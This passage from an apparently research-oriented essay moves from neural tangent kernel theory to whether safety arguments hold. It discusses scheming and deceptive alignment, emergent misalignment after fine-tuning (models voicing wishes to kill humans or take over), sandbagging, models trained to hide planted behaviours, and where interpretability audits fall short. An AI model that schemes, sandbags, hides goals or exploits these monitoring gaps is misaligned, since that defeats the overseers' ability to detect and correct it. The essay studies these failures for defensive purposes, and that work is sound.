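which starts at α². During training in very small steps, u² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when αuv = 1. Since (u² + v²)² = (u² − v²)² + 4u²v², the final kernel is

K = α²√(1 + 4/α²)

At α = 100, the kernel grows by about 0.02%. The weight v only has to move from 0 to 0.01 to produce the right output, and u barely changes. At α = 1, the kernel grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24, and the weights end at u = 1.27 and v = 0.79. The theory, which assumes a constant kernel, predicts that the error falls by 90% in a time of 2.30, but it takes 1.50.

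Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave the name lazy training to the case where a model behaves like its linear approximation until training ends. For the squared loss, they showed that this happens when

‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖D²f‖ / ‖Df‖² ≪ 1

Here f₀ is the starting output, Df is the gradient at the start and D²f measures how quickly the gradient changes. The left-hand side is small if the weights can close the gap between the output and the target without moving far enough to change the gradient much. In the two-weight model the left-hand side equals 1 × α/α² = 1/α, which is 0.01 for α = 100 and 1 for α = 1.

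Chizat and colleagues argue that almost any model, whatever its width, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough number. Width matters because the usual scaling of wide networks has the same effect as such a multiplier. Suppose a layer has n units, each with its own weights u and v starting at 1 and 0, and the network adds up the products uvx and divides by √n. All the units change in the same way during training, so the output is √n·uvx, which is the two-weight model with α = √n. A layer of 10,000 units then corresponds to α = 100.

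### How the mismatch came to light

Chizat and colleagues suggested in December 2018 that lazy training was too simple to explain the success of neural networks. The first large set of experiments seemed to contradict this. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that the gap between a network and its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows, if the training steps are below a critical size. In their experiments on real images, a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 pictures, closely followed its linear approximation. So did a much larger image network trained on all 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The paper concluded that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in this regime.

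Lee and colleagues chose steps small enough for the theory to hold, and they gave every layer of the large network 1,024 channels, the image-network equivalent of units. They also reported that the error grew with the amount of training data, and that some layers of modern networks might be far from the linear regime. Their experiments are good evidence that the theory describes networks built to satisfy it, but much weaker evidence about networks built to perform well.

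In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019), Arora, Du and colleagues found a way to calculate the exact kernel for infinitely wide image networks and compared its accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that of ordinary networks of the same design. The best kernel classified 77.4% of the pictures correctly, about ten percentage points more than the best result then reported for a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, a closely related method. The matching 11-layer network got 82.9%, so the kernel made about a third more mistakes. Arora and colleagues wrote that theories of this regime probably could not fully explain the success of neural networks.

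Chizat and colleagues then added experiments to their paper. They made two widely used image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, seven or eight times wider and trained each twice, once normally and once with its output multiplied by ten million to force lazy training.

| Network | Fixed kernel or lazy version | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues, 3 layers with averaging | 70.5% | 63.8% |
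| Arora and colleagues, 11 layers with averaging | 77.4% | 82.9% |
| Arora and colleagues, 21 layers without averaging | 64.1% | 75.6% |
| Chizat and colleagues, VGG-11 | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| Chizat and colleagues, ResNet-18 | 56.7% | 91.0% |

"Averaging" means the network averages each feature over the whole picture before classifying the picture. The kernel did better than ordinary networks when the networks were shallow, but worse as they became deeper. In the experiments by Chizat and colleagues, the lazy versions made four to five times as many mistakes.

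That gap overstates how much accuracy is lost by using a fixed kernel. The lazy VGG-11 and ResNet-18 classified only 61% and 55% of their training images correctly, because some parts of the linear problem were extremely slow to learn. Other methods that do not learn their own features had reached 82% and 84% on the same task. The comparison still shows that the ordinary networks were not training lazily. Chizat and colleagues did not deny that very wide networks can be lazy, but they claimed that the ones that perform well are far from that limit.

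Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured the kernel while networks trained with ordinary settings. In a 20-layer image network, it changed rapidly during the first few epochs, or passes through the training data, and then at a steady rate. Within three to four epochs, the changed kernel outperformed the starting one by a factor of three. They also trained networks normally and then switched to the linear approximation around the weights reached by that point. Switching after 15% to 45% of the training time was enough to match full training. A linear theory can therefore describe the later part of training fairly well, but only with a kernel shaped by the earlier part.

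### Why a fixed kernel learns no features

A network's features are the quantities its hidden layers compute, such as whether a picture contains an edge or whether a word names a city. In feature learning, these quantities change substantially during training. In the two-weight model, the hidden layer computes ux. Training raises that value by 27% at α = 1 but by only 0.005% at α = 100, where the network fits its target with nearly the same feature it started with.

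In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, the kernel depends only on design choices, so the training data cannot affect which inputs count as similar. *Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) makes the same point about infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which average over many possible settings of the weights instead of training one. *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) calls this inability to learn features from data a "fatal weakness" of the theory as a model of practical networks. Much of modern AI depends on pretraining, in which a network learns features from one large body of data and reuses them for other tasks, and a network that learns no features gains nothing from it.

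Yang and Hu showed the difference with Word2Vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that words with related meanings get similar lists. In the kernel limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. In networks that learned features, cities and states separated into distinct groups, more clearly in wider networks.

Networks in the two regimes can also fit the same training data but give different outputs on new inputs. Yang and Hu describe an earlier result about a simple class of networks with one effective weight per input. Among all the sets of weights that fit the training data, training in the kernel regime leads to the one with the smallest sum of squares, and training in the extreme feature-learning regime leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Suppose the only training example has inputs (1, 2) and target 2. The kernel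 regime gives weights of 0.4 and 0.8, and the extreme feature-learning regime gives 0 and 1. On the new input (1, 0), the first network outputs 0.4 and the second outputs 0. Someone who assumed the wrong regime would be wrong about which inputs the network relies on.

### A different infinite limit

An infinitely wide network can still learn features. Yang and Hu studied a family of rules for scaling the weights, the multipliers and the learning rate as a network gets wider. They proved that, for every rule in the family under which training neither blows up nor stands still, the infinite network either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both.

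For example, if the layer of n identical units divides the sum of the products by n instead of √n, and the learning rate rises in proportion to n to compensate, the output is uvx at any width. This is the two-weight model with α = 1.

| Units in the layer | Kernel growth when dividing by √n | Kernel growth when dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124% | 124% |
| 100 | 2% | 124% |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 124% |
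| Infinitely many | none | 124% |

For a single hidden layer, dividing by n is equivalent to the rule Yang and Hu recommend, the Maximal Update Parametrization. In deeper networks, this rule lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. Yang and Hu also proved that the default settings in PyTorch, a standard neural network library, lead to the kernel limit as the network gets wider and the learning rate shrinks enough to keep training stable. Real networks with these settings still learn features because their width is finite.

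Yang and Hu calculated their feature-learning limit exactly for Word2Vec and for recognising handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks, the infinite network outperformed the kernel theory and the finite networks, and the finite networks approached its performance as they grew wider. Their limit therefore approximates wide networks better than the kernel theory does on these tasks. But it is harder to use, because the kernel theory has a short formula for the final outputs, while the new limit requires tracking the distribution of each layer's activity through every training step.

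### What the theory is still good for

By 2026, theorists treated the kernel regime as a solvable special case. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin, Jacot and 11 colleagues (2026) list it alongside the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists study because they can solve them completely. They describe lazy training and feature learning as one of several pairs of limits that help to explain real networks. They hope for a wider theory, which they call learning mechanics, and think it should be explicit about where it stops applying. They also say that theory still plays little role in everyday AI practice.

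The kernel theory is accurate at the start of training, since every smooth model stays close to its linear approximation for a while. It also explains why networks learn some patterns before others. The errors split into independent components, each shrinking at its own rate. For a set of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.0457 for the fastest component and 0.00108 for the next, so the second takes about 42 times as long to learn. Stopping training early therefore keeps the main patterns and leaves out the slow ones, which are often noise.

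Researchers can also use the linear approximation as a control, because the difference between it and the real network shows how much feature learning contributes. As a practical use of the work on scaling, Simon and colleagues cite the transfer of training settings from small models to large ones, which relies on rules like the one Yang and Hu proposed.

### A theorem about the wrong regime

In 2019, a developer could have argued that training would not give a very wide model a new internal detector for safety tests. The argument would be that training barely changes the hidden layers of very wide networks, so the finished model could contain no detector that its random starting weights lacked. In the limit of infinite width, under the usual scaling, this conclusion follows from theorems. For a real network it could easily be false, because training creates new detectors for whatever helps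 reduce the loss.

The proofs do not establish that their assumptions fit the network. If there is only a 10% chance that a network trains lazily, the theorem can cut a 3% risk to 2.7% at best. A rough argument about networks that do learn features, with a 60% chance of being sound, could cut the same risk to 1.2%. The theorem is also easier to overrate, because a reader who knows that the proof is correct may not ask whether the network trains lazily.

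In the two-weight model with α = 1, the fixed kernel predicts a training time of 2.30, which is 54% longer than the true time of 1.50. A cruder method holds the kernel constant at 1.62, the average of its starting and final values, 1 and 2.24. This method predicts 1.42, only 5% below the true time, although nobody has bounded its error.

The proofs that cover finite networks require widths far beyond normal practice. Arora and colleagues proved that the starting kernel is close to its infinite-width value if every layer has at least about L⁶/ε⁴ units, ignoring a constant and a logarithmic factor, where L is the number of hidden layers and ε sets the allowed error. For ten layers and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion units per layer, while their own networks had 1,024 channels. This width is sufficient but not necessary, so narrower networks may also match the theory, but the evidence for that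 comes from experiments rather than the theorem.

### Checks that would have exposed the mismatch

Most of the checks that would have exposed the mismatch are easy to run. Before training, a developer can estimate the left-hand side of the criterion of Chizat and colleagues. A value far below 1 supports the lazy approximation. A large value is a warning but doesn't rule out lazy training, because the criterion is sufficient but not necessary.

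During training, the developer can measure how far the kernel moves. Fort and colleagues calculate K for the same set of inputs at two different times and compare the two matrices:

S = 1 − Tr(K₁K₂) / √(Tr(K₁²) Tr(K₂²))

S is 0 if the matrices have the same proportions, and it rises as their proportions diverge. For two inputs, if K₁ has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere (unrelated inputs) and K₂ has 1s everywhere (identical inputs), S is about 0.29. S ignores overall size, so it would be exactly 0 for the two-weight model at α = 1, even though that model's kernel, a single number, more than doubles. A developer therefore needs to record the kernel's size as well.

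Chizat and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of rectifiers that are active on the same inputs before and after training. This share averaged 100% in their lazy networks. The most direct check is to train the linear approximation alongside the real network and compare their accuracy, which they also did.

Such checks have to use the network that the claim is about. Lee and colleagues measured how much the kernel moved and found that the movement shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, but their networks were learning from 128 pictures of digits, a setting where the theory works. Step size also matters, because with the larger steps that people normally use, training often raises the curvature λ until ηλ is about 2. A theory with a fixed kernel cannot produce this pattern, which is called the edge of stability.

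Even if a network's kernel barely changes on ordinary inputs during training, this is incomplete evidence about rare behaviour, because the kernel could change a great deal on a hidden trigger.

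## Arguments about how training generalizes

Useful networks mostly learn features as they train, so a theory that supports claims about them has to describe feature learning. Simon and colleagues argue that such a theory is emerging. They call it learning mechanics because it would describe movement under forces, as branches of physics do. Here the weights move and the gradients push them. They cite five lines of evidence:

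| Line of evidence | Example | What it helps people predict |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that people can solve exactly | Networks with the rectifiers removed | The order in which a network learns the parts of its task |
| Simplifying limits | Infinitely wide networks | Whether features change during training |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | Average loss, from a model's size, data and computation |
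| Theories of training settings | Rules for adjusting the learning rate | Good settings for a large model, from tests on a small one |
| Behaviour that many systems share | Different designs that generate nearly identical images | Which findings will carry over to other networks |

Most of these predictions concern averages over many weights or inputs. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case. A worst-case bound covers every input but is often too loose to use, as with the verification tools described earlier. A prediction that is accurate for the average can still be far off for individual cases.

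Some proponents of learning mechanics give safety as one of three reasons to build the theory, along with scientific understanding and practical engineering. They argue that regulators will struggle to govern a technology that nobody can describe clearly, and that the theory could give researchers firmer foundations for working out what trained networks compute. They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of a network's internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its personality and goals to psychology. They place learning mechanics farthest from psychology, which covers questions about a model's aims.

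### Tuning a large model on a small one

The learning rate η sets how far each training step moves the weights. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n trainable weights, and its error is the output minus the target. One step subtracts η times the error from each weight, so it subtracts nη times the error from the output. With 100 weights and η = 0.001, each step removes 10% of the error. With 10,000 weights and the same η, each step subtracts ten times the error, so the error grows ninefold and changes sign. Setting η = 0.1/n removes 10% per step for any n.

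The Maximal Update Parametrization, the scaling rule introduced earlier, makes this kind of correction for every layer of a real network. Simon and colleagues show results for transformers trained on Wikipedia text, where the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider under standard settings but stayed nearly constant under this rule. Developers can therefore search for a good rate on a small, cheap model and reuse it on a large one.

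The method can tolerate a fairly large error. In the example, a learning rate that is 20% too low removes 8% of the error per step instead of 10%, so training takes about a quarter more steps, and the developer can see the loss falling slowly. The theory concerns infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say it does not fully explain why the transfer works so well at practical widths.

Another success is predicting where sharpness levels off at the edge of stability, described earlier. Sharpness (the loss's greatest curvature in any direction) rises during training and levels off at about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives about 200. The prediction needs no fitted constants. Sharpness stops there because oscillations at larger values push the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it rises in realistic networks.

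### Average loss and rare catastrophes

Suppose a theory predicts that a language model's average loss will be 2.00, with an error of at most 1%, so the true value lies between 1.98 and 2.02. Suppose also that a catastrophic answer adds 100 to the loss on that input. If the model gives such answers on one input in a million, its average loss rises by 0.0001, which is 200 times smaller than the allowed error. The prediction is therefore compatible with a catastrophe rate of zero, one in a million or even one in 10,000.

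Ruling out a rate of one in a billion in this way would require predicting the average loss to within about five parts in 100 million. Better theories of average loss are unlikely to be that precise, but the mechanistic estimates described earlier avoid the problem by calculating the rare event's probability directly. Another approach is to argue about what kind of model results from training, since a model without harmful aims should deliberately fail less often.

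### The counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks how likely training is to produce deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming. A schemer understands that it is being trained and has goals that extend beyond the episode, the period over which training rewards its actions. It earns high reward because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. The counting argument for expecting schemers has four steps:

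1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If training rewards collecting gold coins, the model must want gold coins, something that nearly always accompanies them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, because good behaviour in training would serve all of them.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that earn high reward than non-schemers that do.
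4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Step 2 assumes that scheming works, and in particular that the model's goal would survive training. Carlsmith thinks this is far from obvious. He imagines stacking bricks for a million years to earn money for a charity, while a machine keeps adjusting his brain to make him stack better. He might finish with different values. If every long-term goal leads to the same behaviour in training, training does nothing to keep the original goal in place.

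Carlsmith doesn't fully accept the move from step 3 to step 4. A man who prefers Mexican food will probably eat at a Mexican restaurant even if his neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith relies more on a looser version of the argument, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody explains why training would avoid them. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that pursue goals and understand their situation, and says this is a gut estimate.

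Carlsmith also explains how training could overcome the greater number of schemer-like goals. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, 100 training steps that each ruled out half of the remaining schemer-like goals would cancel the advantage. Scheming may also require extra computation. If a model can do 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence, a schemer that uses ten of them to decide to behave well uses 0.1% of its capacity. Carlsmith estimates that representing a more complicated goal such as honesty takes at most a millionth of a large model's weights, a share a thousand times smaller. He calls this a toy calculation, and it compares computing steps with weights, which may not be equally valuable to the model.

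### The reply from overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to a case where we know the answer. A network that overfits gets its training examples right and fails on new ones. Only a few functions generalize correctly, while an overfitting network can do anything on new inputs. By this reasoning, there are more ways to overfit, so we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

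In one example, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of functions that fit the training problems is 19,999 multiplied by itself about 100 million times. Almost all of these functions get most other sums wrong, but the network did generalize to new problems.

Researchers have found the bad solutions by deliberately training networks to do badly on new data, so training can reach them. These networks were nearly perfect on the training set but scored below 53% on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Their weights were often close to those of an ordinary network that scored 98.5% on the test set.

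Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice to be fair. They also reject the idea that a model stores its goal in a separate slot. They think a network learns many habits suited to different situations and that people describe the resulting behaviour afterwards as a "goal", so training doesn't pick one from a list of possible goals. They put the probability that scheming arises by itself at perhaps 0.1% or less.

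### What is left of the counting argument

I think the strict version fails, because counting functions gives the wrong answer about overfitting. But in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, several people defend a count that weights each possibility by its simplicity. Suppose 100 bits describe a network's weights. A rule that needs 10 of them leaves 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ settings of the weights implement it, while a rule that needs 60 leaves 40 free and has only 2⁴⁰. The simpler rule has about 10¹⁵ times as many. Ordinary addition needs far fewer bits than a table of arbitrary answers, so the weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add.

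The weighted version avoids the overfitting objection, but its conclusion no longer follows from the number of possible goals. It depends on whether scheming for some goal takes fewer bits to specify than behaving well for its own sake. One commenter asks what counting adds once simplicity supplies the weights. People still use the general form of the argument. A May 2026 post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, includes the condition that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, but training may well be such a reason.

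Another exchange in the comments concerns a game-playing model that learned to run right instead of collecting the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of its training levels. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed this. So training can produce the wrong aim, and slightly more varied data can correct it. More varied data would not correct a schemer, because it would collect the coin wherever it was placed in training.

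Rejecting the counting argument doesn't justify a figure of 0.1%. Going from 25% to 0.1% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 333 against scheming, and showing that an argument is worthless only takes us back to whatever we believed without it. Belrose and Pope also offer some positive reasons to doubt scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, but a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. These reasons are also non-rigorous derivations, and nobody has tested them on schemers.

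In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano worries that if a capable model happened to drift towards an ambitious long-term goal, it would have a reason to look well aligned in every test, so further training would reinforce the drift. This worry does not depend on counting goals. He also describes a failure in which penalties for bad behaviour produce a model that still seeks reward but tries harder not to get caught. He thinks the evidence of the last few years has made this failure look more likely.

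### Free energy and simple solutions

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, gives the weighted count a precise form. It describes a Bayesian learner, which starts with probability spread over all settings of the weights and then favours the settings that fit the data. After n training samples, each setting's probability is multiplied by e⁻ⁿᴸ, where L is its average loss. The total probability of the settings near a particular solution is roughly e⁻ᶠ, where F is the free energy:

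F = nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural, and smaller terms are left out. Here λ is the learning coefficient, not the curvature that the same letter stood for earlier. It measures how quickly the set of good weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. Suppose two models have one weight w each, and the first has loss w² and the second w⁴. To keep the loss below 10⁻⁸, w must be within 0.0001 of zero in the first model but only within 0.01 in the second, a range 100 times wider. λ is 1/2 for the first model and 1/4 for the second. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many settings of the weights do almost the same thing.

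The learner favors the solution with the lower F, which can be a simpler one with a slightly higher loss. With a million samples, log n is about 13.8, so lowering λ by 10 reduces F by 138, and a loss increase of 0.00014 cancels that reduction. With a billion samples, a loss increase of only about 0.0000002 cancels the effect of the same change in λ.

The preference can therefore switch during learning. If a complex solution's loss is 0.001 lower than a simple solution's and its λ is 10 higher, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 117,000 samples, and the complex one after that. Simon and colleagues say that researchers who apply this theory to neural networks are trying to understand training as a sequence of such transitions.

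An honest model and a schemer might have the same training loss. The term nL would then be equal for both, and their relative probability would depend on λ. With a million samples, a solution whose λ is lower by 1 would be a million times as probable. The question about simplicity therefore has a definite answer in principle, but calculating it for a large model would require first finding both the honest and the deceptive solution, then λ for each.

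The formula also assumes Bayesian learning, and gradient descent need not behave that way. A Bayesian learner compares all settings of the weights at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from its random start and can settle in a nearby solution even if a distant one has a much lower free energy. Gradient descent is also biased toward some solutions in ways the formula leaves out. With a learning rate of 0.01, for instance, it can't stay at a solution whose sharpness is well above 200, however low that solution's free energy is. Results from singular learning theory are therefore theorems about a different learner, and applying them to real training adds an unproven step.

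### Emergent misalignment

Researchers can also judge these theories by whether they could have predicted surprising results. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small dataset of insecure code. According to Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), the model then expressed willingness to kill humans and a wish to take over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material, did not show this effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

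The size of the effect depends on how people measure it. In the original study, the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that rates also vary with the model that judges the answers, the scoring threshold and the training setup, and that a fine-tuned model may simply have become less capable.

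Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, with a rise of 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Other researchers have produced it without fine-tuning on code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports it at rates of 27% to 35% on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on medical, financial or sports data.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open models on insecure code. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect consistently. If researchers had tested only the smaller models, a theory that predicted no effect would have looked correct. But this size threshold may not apply to other data, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters.

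### Which theories could have predicted it

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, according to Li and colleagues. A theory of average loss would not have warned them. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, a large model had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then grew sharply while the model learned the rest of the task. Someone who had perfectly predicted the coding task's learning curve would have concluded that training was almost finished. In five of the seven runs that showed emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding performance.

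A model that writes insecure code could behave in many different ways elsewhere, so by the counting argument we might expect some unintended change. But the argument doesn't predict which change, and it would fit just as well if the model became rude, incoherent or inclined to reply in French.

Simplicity is a better explanation, but people proposed it after seeing the result. *Follow the Gradient* reports Soligo and colleagues' argument that a general tendency to misbehave is a more stable solution, with a lower loss, than misbehaving only in code. Before the experiment, somebody could just as easily have argued that the simplest change to a well-behaved model was a narrow one. If a theory fits both outcomes equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the outcome is no evidence for it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation by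 varying the learning schedule to look for a solution with a similar training loss and better behaviour. They found no strong example. This is modest support, since a few schedules explore only a small part of the possible weights.

Li and colleagues come closest to a forecast. Before fine-tuning six models, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training data and on 822 ordinary prompts that a model could answer harmfully, then measured how far each prompt's activity was from the training-data average. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

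The kernel theory would suggest a pattern like this, since in that theory correcting the network on one example changes its output most on inputs it treats as similar. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear, so the resemblance may not be a coincidence. But the kernel compares gradients rather than activity, and the theory alone does not imply that the change will be towards malice.

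The correlation is also weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance. Li and colleagues already knew the effect existed, and their main figure uses the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, although many other layers showed the same pattern. They scored answers with another language model, whose ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with human ratings. They also averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides the exceptions that matter most for safety. A stricter test would be to publish predictions for a new dataset before anyone fine-tunes a model on it.

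Arguments about how training generalizes do have exceptions. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless behaviour. The second round greatly reduced misalignment on the standard tests, but the model still sometimes gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original code examples. A developer who knew what the training data was might have used distance from it to decide where to look.

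## Arguments from a model's internal structure

Researchers can look inside the finished model instead of predicting what training will produce. If they find nothing suspicious, they might claim that the model contains no mechanism for deceiving its overseers. To support this claim, they would have to show that their method could detect such a mechanism and that they searched the whole model, on inputs that would activate the mechanism. What they did find would also have to account for the model's behaviour, since the mechanism could otherwise be in a part of the model they cannot explain.

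### How the tools approximate a network

Most tools read activations, the numbers that a network's layers compute while processing an input. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results and flags the input if the total passes a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using labelled examples, such as true and false statements. The probe works only if the property lies along one direction. Suppose true statements give the activation (1, 0) and false ones give either (1, 2) or (1, −2). The true point lies midway between the false ones, so no linear probe can separate them.

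Probes can still be useful. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. On long agent tasks, the strongest probes outperformed monitors that read only the model's text and cost orders of magnitude more to run. But a model can also deceive people by leaving things out, without saying anything false.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. As *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes, it converts an activation into a much longer list of features, keeps only the largest few and rebuilds the activation from them. Researchers can feed the rebuilt activation into the later layers and see how the output changes. Circuit tracing draws a graph of which features influence which others on one input, and the graph may be quite different on another.

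Ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes, can miss parts that back each other up. If a network outputs max(a, b) and both a and b equal 1, switching off either one changes nothing, while switching off both reduces the output to 0. Testing every pair among 10,000 components would take about 50 million experiments.

A newer tool describes activations in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model together in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One copy turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

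### What the explanations leave out

Researchers often judge these tools by how much of the variation in a model's activations they reproduce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this figure can be misleading. On Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance, but nearly all of it lay along a single direction, which they reproduced almost exactly. They left 33.0% of the variance in the other directions unexplained, about 890 times the reported error. Across the models tested, standard autoencoders left 12–33% of this variance unexplained. The descriptions produced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lose 20–40% of the variance by the researchers' own measure.

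Explaining more of the variance would not settle whether the model is safe, because rare events contribute little to variance, as they do to average loss. An autoencoder that ignored a mechanism affecting one activation in a million would miss only about a millionth of the variance. Even if the unexplained variance is large, much of it may have no effect on behaviour.

A separate problem is that tools that read activations cover only the inputs that auditors run, so the model that misbehaves in 2032 could have normal activations as well as normal behavior until then. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in models trained to keep a secret. When asked directly, a model could refuse without using the secret, so the secret appeared in its activations in only a fraction of runs.

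Auditors also read only part of each run. Natural language autoencoders produce hundreds of words or word fragments (tokens) for every activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled only 50 tokens per response. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, this sampling detected suspicion of being tested less often than the model stated it openly. If a thought is visible at 10 tokens out of 5,000, 50 random tokens have only about a 10% chance of including one of them. The choice of layer also matters. In one model, descriptions taken two-thirds of the way through never mentioned a hidden motive that appeared in descriptions from just before the midpoint.

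### Whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can be plausible and still be wrong about how the network works. One test is to change the explanation and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", and a text description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The edit succeeded about half the time, usually producing "mouse" or "house". The description had therefore at least partly captured something the model used.

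The same description also included a false claim that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) explains why training allows this. The reconstruction score depends on whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation, so a false detail that the second copy ignores does not lower the score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar tool whose explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

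Another worry is that the tool may only be rewriting the text the model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this the usual objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) provide some evidence against it in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to judge facts such as an essay writer's native language. It did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay under almost every wording of the question. The much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the essay alone, so the test cannot show whether descriptions would reveal anything more about a frontier model.

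Their second test, which is closer to the safety claim, measured whether a description could show if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer from Qwen3-8B. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and design changes did not help. Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study in which several activation-reading tools gave researchers no advantage over the transcript alone in predicting how a changed prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious gap because a claim that a model has no mechanism for deception is largely a claim about what it would do under other conditions.

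### Blind audits

Researchers can measure how well auditors do by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people or programs to find it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led by the UK AI Security Institute, reports such a test for sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, three of them benign and two that imitated a weaker model unless the prompt contained a certain cue. A second team, which did not know which were which, spent 160 person-hours trying to tell them apart by prompting, reading transcripts and using probes.

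The second team classified one of the five models correctly. It judged all three benign models to be sandbagging and was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but they also flagged a benign model that the first team had trained to overuse double negatives, so the second team did not trust them. Training each model on a single correct answer was the most useful technique. It restored the sandbaggers' full ability but sometimes improved benign models too. Sparse autoencoders, which Taylor and colleagues tried only after learning the answers, showed some promise.

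In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested tools on a larger scale. They planted 14 behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour at the end of each run. With ordinary conversation alone, one of these guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

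Tools that used the models' internals helped mainly on the easiest models, where they raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools. Some of the failures came from how the agent used the tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent asked generic questions and missed the cheating.

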